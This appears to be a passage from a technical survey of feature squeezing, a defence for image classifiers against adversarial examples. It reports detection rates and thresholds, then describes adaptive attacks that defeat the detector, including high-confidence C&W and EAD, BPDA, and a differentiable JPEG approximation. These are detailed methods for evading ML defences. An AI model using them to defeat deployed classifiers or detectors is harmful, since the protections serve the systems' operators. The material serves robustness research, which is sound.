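An image file can represent far more pictures than a classifier needs to tell apart, and feature squeezing merges many of them into one. On MNIST, reducing each pixel to 1 bit undoes any change of up to 0.3 to a pixel near 0 or 1, so an attacker limited to changes of that size has almost no influence on what the network receives.

A colour photograph leaves the attacker more room. At 4 bits the levels lie 17 steps apart on the 0–255 scale, and an attacker with a budget of 2/255 can push a value to the next level only if it starts within two steps of a rounding boundary. If the photograph uses all values equally often, about 23% of them are close enough, so in a 224 × 224 photograph the attacker can change about 35,000 values by 17 steps each.

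Xu and colleagues attribute the method's success to the smaller search space, though they admit they have no theory of adversarial examples to support this. Their main experiments can't confirm it either, because a static attacker searches the full space of unsqueezed pictures. The experiments test whether squeezing undoes a finished attack and whether it leaves the network's answers on clean pictures unchanged, both of which a detector needs.

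### The score and its threshold

The detector runs the network twice, on the picture x and on the squeezed copy T(x). Each run gives a list of probabilities, one for each label. The score is the L1 distance between the two lists, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \lVert g(x) - g(T(x)) \rVert_1 = \sum_i \left| g(x)_i - g(T(x))_i \right|$$

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat, and a network gives it probabilities of 0.05 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for truck. After median smoothing, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The differences are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, so the score is 1.50. Because each set of probabilities adds up to 1, the score is twice the total probability that moved between labels. It is 0 if the probabilities don't change, and 2 if the network is certain of one label before smoothing and certain of a different one after.

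A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so Xu and colleagues combine several squeezers and keep the highest score. If a 5-bit copy of the same cat gets 0.08, 0.86 and 0.06, its score is only 0.08, but the joint score is still 1.50. They chose the maximum because they assumed that each squeezer works against different perturbations. The drawback is that a clean picture also gets the score of whichever squeezer damages it most.

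To set the threshold, the researchers took half of their clean pictures and chose a value that no more than 5% of them scored above. The best joint detector for CIFAR-10 had a threshold of 1.1402, so it would reject the cat. At that threshold, more than half of the probability has to move between labels before the detector flags a picture, so squeezing can change a picture's label without the picture being rejected. For example, if the network gives an attacked picture 0.40 for cat and 0.60 for dog, and its squeezed copy 0.90 and 0.10, the label returns to cat but the score is only 1.00.

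The thresholds also show how much each squeezer disturbs clean pictures. On MNIST, the threshold was 0.0005 for 1-bit reduction and 0.0390 for a 3 × 3 median filter. On CIFAR-10, 1-bit reduction disturbed so many clean pictures that the threshold rose to 1.9997, almost the maximum, and the detector caught 1.3% of the successful attacks.

### How often squeezing restores the right label

Before testing detection, Xu and colleagues measured how often each network labelled attacked pictures correctly after a squeezer had processed them. They used a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and MobileNet for ImageNet. For each dataset, they took the first 100 pictures the network labelled correctly and applied up to eleven attacks, tuned to produce confident errors. They ran each targeted attack twice, once towards the next label in the list and once towards the label to which the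 network gave the lowest probability.

In the table, the C&W columns show the attacks towards the next label, and the average covers every attack on that dataset.

| Dataset and squeezer | FGSM | I-FGSM | C&W, L∞ | C&W, L2 | C&W, L0 | Average under attack | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 54% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.00% | 99.43% |
| MNIST, 1 bit | 92% | 87% | 100% | 83% | 0% | 62.70% | 99.33% |
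| MNIST, 2 × 2 median | 61% | 16% | 70% | 51% | 39% | 48.10% | 99.28% |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median | 59% | 14% | 43% | 51% | 67% | 55.30% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 21% | 29% | 69% | 84% | 7% | 44.82% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 38% | 56% | 84% | 87% | 88% | 77.27% | 89.29% |
| ImageNet, none | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 2.78% | 69.70% |
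| ImageNet, 4 bits | 5% | 4% | 66% | 84% | 38% | 52.11% | 68.00% |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 22% | 28% | 75% | 81% | 85% | 68.11% | 65.40% |

The MNIST results follow almost directly from the size of the changes. The L∞ version of C&W changed its most altered pixel by about 0.25 on average, so black pixels stayed below the cutoff of 0.5 and white ones above it, and 1-bit reduction restored every label. The L2 version changed its most altered pixel by about 0.66, enough to cross the cutoff, and accuracy fell to 83%. The L0 version turned black pixels almost fully white, so 1-bit reduction rounded them to white and accuracy stayed at zero.

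How well median smoothing works against an attack depends on how many pixels in a window the attack changed, not on how much it changed them. The L0 attack changed about 5% of the pixels in an MNIST digit (some 37), and the 3 × 3 filter restored the correct label for two thirds of the images. On ImageNet, the same attack changed only 0.3% of the pixels, and even the 2 × 2 filter restored 85% of the labels.

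The two squeezers' roles are less distinct on colour pictures. The 2 × 2 median filter did better than 4-bit reduction against nearly every attack, including those that make small changes all over the picture. This may be partly because neighbouring pixels move by different amounts, some up and some down, so the median in a smooth region stays close to the original value. However, the filter lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 94.84% to 89.29%, which is one reason to use it in a detector and leave the classifier's own input unfiltered. Non-local means, a third squeezer that averages similar patches from a wider area of the picture, kept accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures at 91.18% but restored only 53.00% of labels under attack.

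Neither bit-depth reduction nor median smoothing restored much accuracy against FGSM. With 4-bit reduction, MobileNet's accuracy rose from 1% to 5%. FGSM had changed nearly every pixel value by about two grey levels, and neither operation reliably removes such dense changes, because rounding turns them into fewer but larger changes and the median of shifted pixels is also shifted.

Rounding to 4 bits can't undo a change from black to white, but on ImageNet it still restored 38% of the labels after the L0 attack that targeted the next label and 67% after the one that targeted the least likely label. Rounding also alters the pixels the attack left unchanged, which was presumably enough to move some of these images back across the decision boundary.

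Xu and colleagues also combined 1-bit reduction with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. They tested this on all 10,000 MNIST test images. Against FGSM at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network with the 1-bit filter reached 93.03% accuracy, and a network trained on FGSM images reached 92.38% without the filter. A network trained on PGD images did better than the filter at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, but its accuracy fell to 14.84% at 0.4, which was beyond the strength used in training. At 0.4, the filter alone gave 87.60%, and the two together gave 94.21%. The filter still helps at this strength because a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6, so the cutoff still separates them.

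### The companion paper on C&W attacks

In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) also tested the 2 × 2 median filter alone on a larger set of C&W images. They attacked 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with all three versions of the attack. Nearly every targeted attack produced the attacker's chosen label without the filter, but fewer than 6% did with it. Under untargeted attack, the filter raised accuracy from zero to at least 81% on MNIST and 66% on CIFAR-10.

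They suggest that C&W is vulnerable because it changes a picture as little as it can, which leaves little for the filter to remove. Comparing the two papers gives this some support. In the companion paper, which mostly kept the attacks' default settings, the filter restored 87.9% of labels against the targeted L2 version on MNIST, 93.6% against L∞ and 75.8% against L0. In the longer paper, which tuned the attacks for confident errors, the same filter restored 51%, 70% and 39%. The networks also differed, and CIFAR-10 shows no such drop, so confidence may not fully explain the drop on MNIST.

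For detection, Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures. On MNIST, the detector was right 98.80% of the time and wrongly flagged 1.73% of clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 87.50%, and it wrongly flagged 20.27% of clean pictures. They attributed the weaker CIFAR-10 results to the network, which labelled only 78.3% of the first 1,000 clean pictures correctly and whose predictions were unstable even without an attack.

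### Detection with several squeezers

In the longer paper, Xu and colleagues again used their stronger networks and the rule of 5% false positives. The best joint detector combined 1-bit reduction with the 2 × 2 median for MNIST, and 5-bit reduction, the 2 × 2 median and non-local means for the colour datasets. The table gives the share of successful attacks each detector caught. Targeted attacks again aimed for the next label. Xu and colleagues left out DeepFool on MNIST because its images were unrecognizable, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed too much memory.

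| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| I-FGSM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| C&W, L∞ | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| C&W, L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
| C&W, L0 | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| JSMA | 100% | 83.7% | – |
| All attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Clean pictures flagged | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |

The overall rates depend on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of C&W, which the detector caught almost every time. An attacker who used only FGSM would get about four out of five images that fool the classifier past the detector. FGSM is also the fastest of these attacks, taking 0.02 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 225 seconds for the L∞ version of C&W.

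Xu and colleagues were surprised that two earlier attacks, FGSM and I-FGSM, were the hardest to detect on the colour datasets. They suspected that these attacks make larger perturbations than the more advanced ones, while their squeezers are suited to small perturbations. Their measurements support this explanation for FGSM but not for I-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, FGSM's perturbations had nearly twice the Euclidean length of those from the L∞ version of C&W, but I-FGSM's were smaller than C&W's both in length and in their largest change. The attacks' objectives may matter more than the size of their perturbations. C&W searches for the smallest change that meets its goal, whereas I-FGSM keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and some of the excess may survive squeezing.

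Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so a defender needs no examples of attacks to set it. But they chose the squeezers by trying several combinations and keeping the one that did best across all the attacks, so the rates in the table are probably a little better than the same detectors would achieve against a new attack.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem, since most pictures a classifier receives are clean. If 10 of every 10,000 photographs were attacks, then at the ImageNet rates the detector would catch eight or nine of them and also reject about 830 clean photographs. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Xu and colleagues had to raise theirs to compare feature squeezing with MagNet, a detector that filters pictures with a trained neural network. When they allowed only 1.28% false positives on CIFAR-10, feature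 squeezing caught 61.88% of successful attacks, down from 84.5%, and MagNet caught 50.46%. On MNIST, with 0.40% false positives, MagNet caught 95.61% and feature squeezing caught 78.75%.

### Larger perturbations from attackers who ignore the detector

Detection rates on colour pictures were much lower in an independent test. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) compared eight detectors on the same networks, with attackers who had full access to the classifier but knew nothing about the detector. They used nearly the same squeezers as Xu and colleagues and again set the threshold for about 5% false positives. Feature squeezing detected an average of 94.61% of successful attacks on MNIST, but only 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.07% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 28.55% on Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs with 200 labels).

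Much of the difference comes from the perturbation budget. When Aldahdooh and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 73.59% of the successful adversarial images at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 45.36% at 0.5. It caught 8.2% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 0.2% at 16/255. They concluded that the squeezers suit only small distortions. That is a strict limit, because Dziugaite and colleagues had found that even a change of ten grey levels, which is more than the 8/255 budget allows, was barely visible to an untrained eye.

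At 16/255, the detector flagged a far smaller share of attacked pictures than of clean ones (5.07%). The score measures only whether the network's predictions before and after squeezing agree. If a perturbation is strong enough to survive squeezing, the network gives the same wrong answer both times and the score is close to zero. The detector is more likely to flag a clean picture because some clean pictures lie near a boundary between labels and change label when squeezed, while strongly attacked pictures lie far from any boundary.

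Feature squeezing is still a standard point of comparison for new detectors. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, use it as a reference method and note that its success depends on choosing filters to match the attack. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, class it with the heuristic detectors that adaptive attackers routinely bypass. Their own detector also rounds pixel values, but to nearby prime numbers, and a secret bit for each pixel determines whether it is rounded down or up.

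The detection rates that Xu and colleagues and Aldahdooh and colleagues reported in these comparisons are all for static attackers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They ran a small MNIST test of an adaptive attack, which Warren He and colleagues had designed to keep the score below the threshold, but otherwise left robustness against adaptive attackers to further work.

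## Attacks that defeated bit-depth reduction and median smoothing, 2017 to 2018

Reduction to 1 bit turns a grey picture made of 0.49s and 0.51s into a black-and-white image. Xu and colleagues expected their detector to catch such a picture, because the network's input would be grey before squeezing and, say, a clear digit afterwards. The grey picture is also far from any real digit, since moving all 784 pixels of an MNIST image from black or white to the middle of the scale changes it by a Euclidean distance of about 14. A more practical attacker would start from a real digit and push only a few well-chosen pixels across the 0.5 cutoff.

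He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked each squeezer this way, then attacked the detector that combines them. Their attacker knows the network's weights and the defense. They drew 100 random test images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, kept those the network labelled correctly, and tried to make the network give them any wrong label.

### Attacks on single squeezers

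He and colleagues adapted the L2 version of C&W to both squeezers. Rounding gives this attack no usable gradient, so they left it out of the network when computing gradients. After each optimization step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the network mislabelled the rounded copy. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. BPDA, the general method for rounding that followed in 2018, instead takes the gradient at the rounded image. He and colleagues concede that their search isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it failed only on about 1% of the MNIST images at 2 bits.

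Gradients pass through a median filter, as Guo and colleagues also noted, so median smoothing required no such workaround. To attack it, He and colleagues wrote a median filter for their software, placed it in front of the network and ran the ordinary attack on the filter and network together.

The table gives their results. For the detectors, success means that the network mislabels the image and the detector doesn't flag it.

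| Dataset and defense | Success rate | Mean L2 with defense | Mean L2 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 100% | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 2 bits | 99% | 1.69 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 3 bits | 100% | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 2 × 2 median | 100% | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median | 100% | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 median | 100% | 0.612 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 bits | 100% | 0.945 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 100% | 0.205 | 0.214 |
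| MNIST, detector with 1 bit and 2 × 2 median | 100% | 4.76 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, detector with 3 bits and 2 × 2 median | 100% | 0.601 | 0.214 |

Reducing MNIST to 1 bit was the hardest of these defenses to defeat. Flipping a fully black or white pixel requires a change of at least 0.5, so a perturbation of length 3.86 can flip at most about 60 of them. Pixels with values in between need smaller changes, but MNIST has few. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1.

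On CIFAR-10, 3-bit reduction made the perturbation more than four times longer, increasing its length to 0.945. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, that is about 4 grey levels per value, and He and colleagues call the change imperceptible. Rounding a clean CIFAR-10 image to 3 bits moves it by 2.27 on average, more than twice as much as the attack does.

Median smoothing barely increased the perturbation an attacker needed on either dataset, and the widest filter reduced it. A 5 × 5 window deletes any straight stroke two pixels wide, because the stroke covers only 10 of the 25 pixels. The filter had probably damaged many digits so badly that a small perturbation was enough to cause a misclassification.

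In an appendix, He and colleagues describe another attack on bit-depth reduction that searches only among images that are already rounded. The attack gives each pixel a probability distribution over the allowed levels and draws an image from these distributions. Gumbel-Softmax reparameterization makes it possible to compute gradients for the distributions' parameters, so the optimizer can make useful levels more likely. The attack also succeeded on every image, with mean perturbation lengths of 7.49 on 1-bit MNIST and 2.32 on 3-bit CIFAR-10. Rounding alone accounts for nearly all of the CIFAR-10 figure.

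He and colleagues judged this alternative less efficient, but it shows a weakness in using bit-depth reduction as a detector. If an image already contains only the allowed levels, rounding it again changes almost nothing. The network's output is then nearly the same for both versions, so that squeezer's score is close to zero even if the classification is wrong, and only the other squeezers could detect the attack.

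### The combined detector

The detector is harder to fool because the network's predictions before and after squeezing must also agree. He and colleagues ran two copies of the network during the search, one on the plain image and one behind the median filter, and weighted their gradients equally. They left the rounded copy out of the gradients but included it when they computed the score. They kept an image only if its score was below 0.3076, a threshold from an early version of Xu and colleagues' work.

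On MNIST, the perturbations needed against the two squeezers together were 23% longer than those needed against 1-bit reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 they were 36% shorter than those needed against 3-bit reduction alone, so adding a second squeezer made the attack easier. In their conference slides, He and colleagues explain that the attacker doesn't have to fool the strongest component completely. Rounding can restore the right label without lifting the detector's score above the threshold. In that case, 3-bit reduction alone would have defeated the attack, but the detector accepts the picture with its wrong label.

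The MNIST result depends heavily on the threshold. The attacked digits had a mean score of 0.209, below the threshold of 0.3076 that He and colleagues used. The detector that Xu and colleagues published in 2018 flags any digit that scores above 0.0029, about a seventieth of that mean, so no more than 0.15% of the probability may move between labels. Xu and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.1147 on MNIST even in their companion paper of May 2017, where they wrote that adapting to the detector "appears to be non-trivial". The MNIST detector that He and colleagues defeated was therefore much more lenient than the published one.

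On CIFAR-10, the detector published in 2018 flags only scores above 1.1402, a looser threshold than the one He and colleagues used. Their attacked images had a mean score of 0.168, below the clean images' mean of 0.225. The published detector uses 5-bit reduction and adds non-local means smoothing, so its scores would differ somewhat, but the attacked images' mean score was far below its threshold.

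### The reply from Xu and colleagues

He and colleagues shared their attack code with Xu and colleagues, who ran it against their own MNIST network and the 0.0029 threshold. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of the digits. Xu and colleagues also ran two targeted attacks that He and colleagues hadn't tried. The attack aimed at the next label succeeded on 44%, and the one aimed at the least likely label on 24%. Each digit took about 20 seconds, about 60 times as long as with the original C&W attack. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to their better network and stricter threshold, but they changed both at once, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They didn't test the attack on colour pictures because they had no version of non-local means that worked with its software.

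They also objected that the attack did not limit how much it could change a pixel. In the successful images, the most altered pixel had changed by 0.79 to 0.89 on average. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3, which many papers treat as a reasonable limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of the digits and the targeted attacks on none.

Clipping is a poor substitute for an attack designed to stay within the limit. The optimizer had kept the Euclidean length small by making large changes to a few pixels, and clipping shrank those changes. But an attack designed for the limit would probably have done little better, because 1-bit reduction undoes changes within the limit in most MNIST pixels.

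The comparison also depends on how distortion is measured. By Euclidean length, the adaptive attack's digits are no more distorted than the ones Xu and colleagues used to demonstrate their detector.

| MNIST attack | Next label, mean L2 | Least likely label, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Static C&W, L2 version | 2.87 | 3.22 |
| Static C&W, L∞ version | 4.09 | 4.62 |
| Static C&W, L0 version | 4.54 | 5.11 |
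| Adaptive attack, successful images | 4.14 | 4.67 |

If the static L0 digits are fair tests of the detector, it is hard to dismiss the adaptive ones for being too distorted.

As a countermeasure, Xu and colleagues proposed making the squeezing unpredictable by drawing the cutoff for 1-bit reduction from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17.0% for any wrong label, from 44% to 16.2% for the next label and from 24% to 7.6% for the least likely label. The drop makes sense because an optimizer that keeps changes small raises many black pixels to barely above 0.5, and a cutoff of, for example, 0.55 turns them black again.

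The attacker can respond by searching for an image that works at several cutoffs. Xu and colleagues tested this with cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the success rates rose to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%. These three values cover most cases because about 89% of the defender's random cutoffs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A black pixel now has to rise above 0.6, and the untargeted perturbations became about 30% longer. Xu and colleagues considered many of the resulting digits unrecognizable or suspicious. Randomness made the attack harder in this test but didn't stop it, and only one small set of cutoffs had been tried against it.

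### More confident attacks

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the published detectors by increasing the strength of existing attacks, without including any squeezer in the search for adversarial images. They used the same pretrained networks, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, with 100 random test images from each dataset.

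One of these was EAD, a variant of C&W that also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes. For a target label t it minimizes

$$c\,\max\big(\max_{j\neq t} Z(x)_j - Z(x)_t,\; -\kappa\big) + \beta\lVert x-x_0\rVert_1 + \lVert x-x_0\rVert_2^2$$

where x₀ is the original image and Z holds the network's raw scores. With β = 0 this is the L2 version of C&W. The setting that matters most is κ, the margin by which the target label must lead before the attack stops pushing. According to Sharma and Chen, Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10.

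A larger margin helps because squeezing rarely removes a perturbation entirely. It reduces the wrong label's lead, but a large enough lead remains. Suppose squeezing cuts the lead by 8 points and only two labels are plausible. A lead of 10 shrinks to 2, the wrong label's probability drops from almost 1 to 0.88, and the score is about 0.24, far above the MNIST threshold. A lead of 40 shrinks to 32, the wrong label's probability stays at almost exactly 1, and the score is practically zero.

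By the same arithmetic, the MNIST threshold constrains an attacker much more than the CIFAR-10 threshold. To keep the score below 0.0029 on MNIST, a confident wrong answer must still lead by about 6.5 in logits after squeezing. On CIFAR-10, the score can stay below 1.1402 even if the correct label is slightly ahead in the squeezed copy.

The table shows how often the attacks evaded the joint detectors. The last column gives the mean length of the untargeted perturbations.

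| Dataset | Attack | κ | Any wrong label | Next label | Least likely label | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | C&W | 20 | 15% | 10% | 24% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | C&W | 40 | 87% | 97% | 100% | 3.59 |
| MNIST | EAD | 10 | 24% | 7% | 7% | 2.29 |
| MNIST | EAD | 20 | 80% | 65% | 78% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | EAD | 40 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 |
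| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 50 | 94% | 96% | 90% | 1.55 |

At κ = 20, EAD evaded the detector on MNIST 80% of the time, even though its search ignored the squeezers. Xu and colleagues measured a 68% success rate for their adaptive attack on the same detector, with perturbations of about the same length (2.80, against 2.77 for EAD). The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test digits, but it suggests that a weak search, rather than the detector, limited the adaptive attack to 68%.

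In Sharma and Chen's results, EAD did much better than C&W on MNIST at low κ, where EAD's few large changes cross the cutoff more easily. C&W was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 at κ = 50, although Sharma and Chen write that EAD beat it in every case.

They also let I-FGSM change each pixel by a larger amount. On CIFAR-10, the attack then evaded the detector every time. The untargeted version needed changes of up to 0.07 (18 grey levels), and the targeted versions needed 0.30 (76 levels). Xu and colleagues had tested the attack at 0.008 (2 levels). On MNIST, the untargeted attack also always succeeded, but only with changes of 0.9, which turn black pixels nearly white.

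Xu and colleagues knew from a CAPTCHA paper by Osadchy and colleagues that an attacker could raise the attack's strength, and had replied that this may produce unrecognizable images. Sharma and Chen concede that I-FGSM visibly distorts MNIST images, but describe the distortion from EAD, and from I-FGSM on CIFAR-10, as minimal. They support this with sample pictures, not a test on human viewers. The claim is harder to accept for a targeted change of 76 grey levels. It is most convincing for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where C&W at κ = 30 evaded the detector 78% of the time with a mean perturbation length of 0.71, less than the 0.86 of the FGSM pictures that Xu and colleagues had used.

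### Why MNIST differs from photographs

The adaptive attack on the MNIST detector almost always failed once its changes were clipped to 0.3. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) show that rounding does make MNIST models robust to changes limited in this way. They devised a certificate for rounding defenses, a calculation that can prove for a given image that no perturbation within an L∞ budget will change its label. The certificate confirmed the robustness on MNIST, and tests with their strongest attacks at a budget of 0.3 supported it. The 100% success of He and colleagues is consistent with this result, because their attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which let single pixels change from black to white.

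Chen and colleagues trace the robustness to the way MNIST's pixel values cluster. Rounding withstands an attack if the clusters are further apart than the attacker can move a pixel's value. In a colour photograph the values fill the whole range, so rounding to a few levels destroys detail that the network needs, while many levels lie so close together that a small change moves a value from one to the next. They also tried choosing the levels to suit each dataset, but this didn't solve the problem on CIFAR-10.

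Even on MNIST, a model that is robust to small pixel changes can fail to notice that the digit has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a model that thresholds its input and so ignores any pixel change below about 0.5. An attacker can use such changes to draw grey strokes that make people see a different digit. The two images are identical after thresholding, so the model confidently gives both the original label.

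There is less evidence for ImageNet. Xu and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Sharma and Chen all confined their attacks on the detector to smaller images. Chen and colleagues attacked bit-depth reduction on ImageNet, using BPDA with a smooth approximation of the rounding. Their attack took one step of one grey level against an ordinary network, and ten steps within four grey levels against an adversarially trained one. Rounding didn't substantially improve robustness in either case, nor did it on CIFAR-10 or the GTSRB traffic signs. None of these papers tested the ImageNet detector, which uses three squeezers, against an adaptive attacker. Its threshold of 1.2128 is even looser than the one for CIFAR-10, so there is no obvious reason it would be harder to evade for an attacker who raises the margin.

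## How attackers obtained gradients through JPEG, 2017 to 2024

He and colleagues got past bit-depth reduction by leaving the rounding out of the gradient and checking each candidate image afterwards. JPEG is harder to leave out because it rounds DCT coefficients, and a coefficient that crosses a rounding boundary changes the whole 8 × 8 block. In December 2017, Shin and Song solved this by using a differentiable approximation of JPEG to compute gradients. Two months later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, introduced BPDA, a simpler method that works for both JPEG and bit-depth reduction.

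### What zero gradients hide

At quality 75, the step for coefficient (4,4) is 34. The decoder returns 0 for any value between −17 and 17, and 34 for any value between 17 and 51. The output is constant between jumps, so the chain rule gives a gradient of zero, as it did for 3-bit colour. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting personal photographs from deepfake generators, reports the gradient measured at qualities 50, 75 and 90. It was exactly zero at every pixel through standard JPEG, but non-zero at every pixel when the derivative of the rounding was replaced with 1.

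An attacker who runs FGSM through the real codec therefore gets the original photograph back, so JPEG would look perfectly robust if this were the only test. Shin and Song tested an FGSM attack that ignored JPEG and changed each pixel value by one grey level. It cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on photographs compressed at JPEG quality 75 from 66.3% to 36.8%.

The real JPEG codec masks gradients, and FGSM attacks run through it show two of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. First, attackers who know less about the defense do better than those who know more. Second, attacks fail even with no limit on how much they can change the image. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so an attack that still fails must be searching badly.

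Adversarial examples still exist under JPEG, as they do with 3-bit colour, often within a small perturbation budget. If coefficient (4,4) starts at 10, adding the pattern from the earlier example at ±1 grey level raises it to 18, and its decoded value jumps from 0 to 34. To find this jump, the attacker needs a slope that reflects how the decoded value changes over the whole distance the budget allows.

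### A copy of JPEG with useful slopes

Shin and Song rebuilt the codec from operations that machine-learning software can differentiate. Matrix multiplications perform the colour conversion and the DCT, and averaging over 2 × 2 groups shrinks the colour channels. They left out the lossless packing. For the rounding they substituted

$$\lfloor x \rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3$$

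where x is a coefficient divided by its step and ⌊x⌉ is the nearest whole number. The substitute never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its derivative is 3(x − ⌊x⌉)², which is zero only when x is a whole number.

A coefficient of 8 with a step of 34 gives x = 0.235. True rounding returns 0 with a slope of 0. The substitute returns 0.235³ = 0.013, which the decoder turns into 0.44, and its slope is 3 × 0.235² = 0.166. Dividing by 34 before rounding and multiplying by 34 afterward cancel out in the derivative, so the attacker's gradient for this coefficient is about a sixth of what it would be without JPEG. FGSM and I-FGSM use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so shrinking every coefficient's gradient equally would not affect them, but changing the coefficients' relative weights can.

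The cubic approximation to rounding weights coefficients in a way that suits an attacker. Its slope rises from 0 at a multiple of the quantisation step to 0.75 at a rounding boundary, so the gradient gives most weight to coefficients that a small change can push across the boundary. It also tends to favour coefficients with small steps. A coefficient of 3 has a slope of 0.48 if its step is 5, but only 0.023 if its step is 34. In photographs, most fine-texture coefficients are near zero and have large steps, so the gradient gives them little weight and directs the perturbation towards lower frequencies, which JPEG preserves better.

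The attacker can put this copy in front of the network and run any ordinary gradient attack on the two together. Shin and Song used FGSM and I-FGSM, then tested the resulting images with TensorFlow's real JPEG encoder.

### Attacks tuned to one quality, and to several

The attacks used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images against a network defended with JPEG at quality 75, 50 or 25. The targeted attack ran I-FGSM for ten steps towards the label 500 places further along the list of 1,000. The table shows how often the network gave that label.

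| Budget | JPEG in the attacker's search | No defense | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/255 | None | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 7/255 | Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| 7/255 | None, 75, 50 and 25 together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |
| 9/255 | None | 98.3% | 25.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 9/255 | Quality 75 | 72.3% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| 9/255 | None, 75, 50 and 25 together | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 82.9% |

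With a budget of 7/255, the static attack succeeded against JPEG at quality 25 on 0.1% of pictures, or one in 1,000. The adaptive attack raised this to 69.1%. Shin and Song report a success rate up to 691 times greater, which is the ratio of these two figures. One more success for the static attack would have halved that ratio, but the increase would still have been large.

An attack tuned to quality 25 alone succeeded on only 1.3% of the pictures when the network had no defense. JPEG's rounding can explain this. At quality 25, coefficient (4,4) has a step of 136 and a rounding boundary at 68. If the coefficient starts at 60, a pattern of ±1.25 grey levels raises it to 70, and the decoder's output jumps from 0 to 136, so the network receives the pattern at ±17 levels. At quality 50, where the step is 68, and at quality 75, both 60 and 70 round to 68, so the pattern has no effect on the output.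 Without JPEG, the network receives the pattern at its original ±1.25 levels. A perturbation built from such jumps relies on JPEG to amplify it at one setting, and it loses most of its effect when the defender changes that setting.

To avoid this, Shin and Song attacked four copies of the network at once, one without JPEG and one for each quality. If Lᵢ is the loss of copy i, their untargeted attack followed the combined gradient

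$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{\exp(L_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(L_j)}\right)\nabla_{x'} L_i$$

The weights are largest for the copies on which the attack has fooled the model least. With losses of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the weights are 0.98, 0.96, 0.89 and 0.18, so the last copy, which the model already gets badly wrong, has little effect on the search. In the targeted tests, this ensemble attack worked well at every setting. At quality 25 it did better than the attack designed for that quality, though its perturbations were slightly larger.

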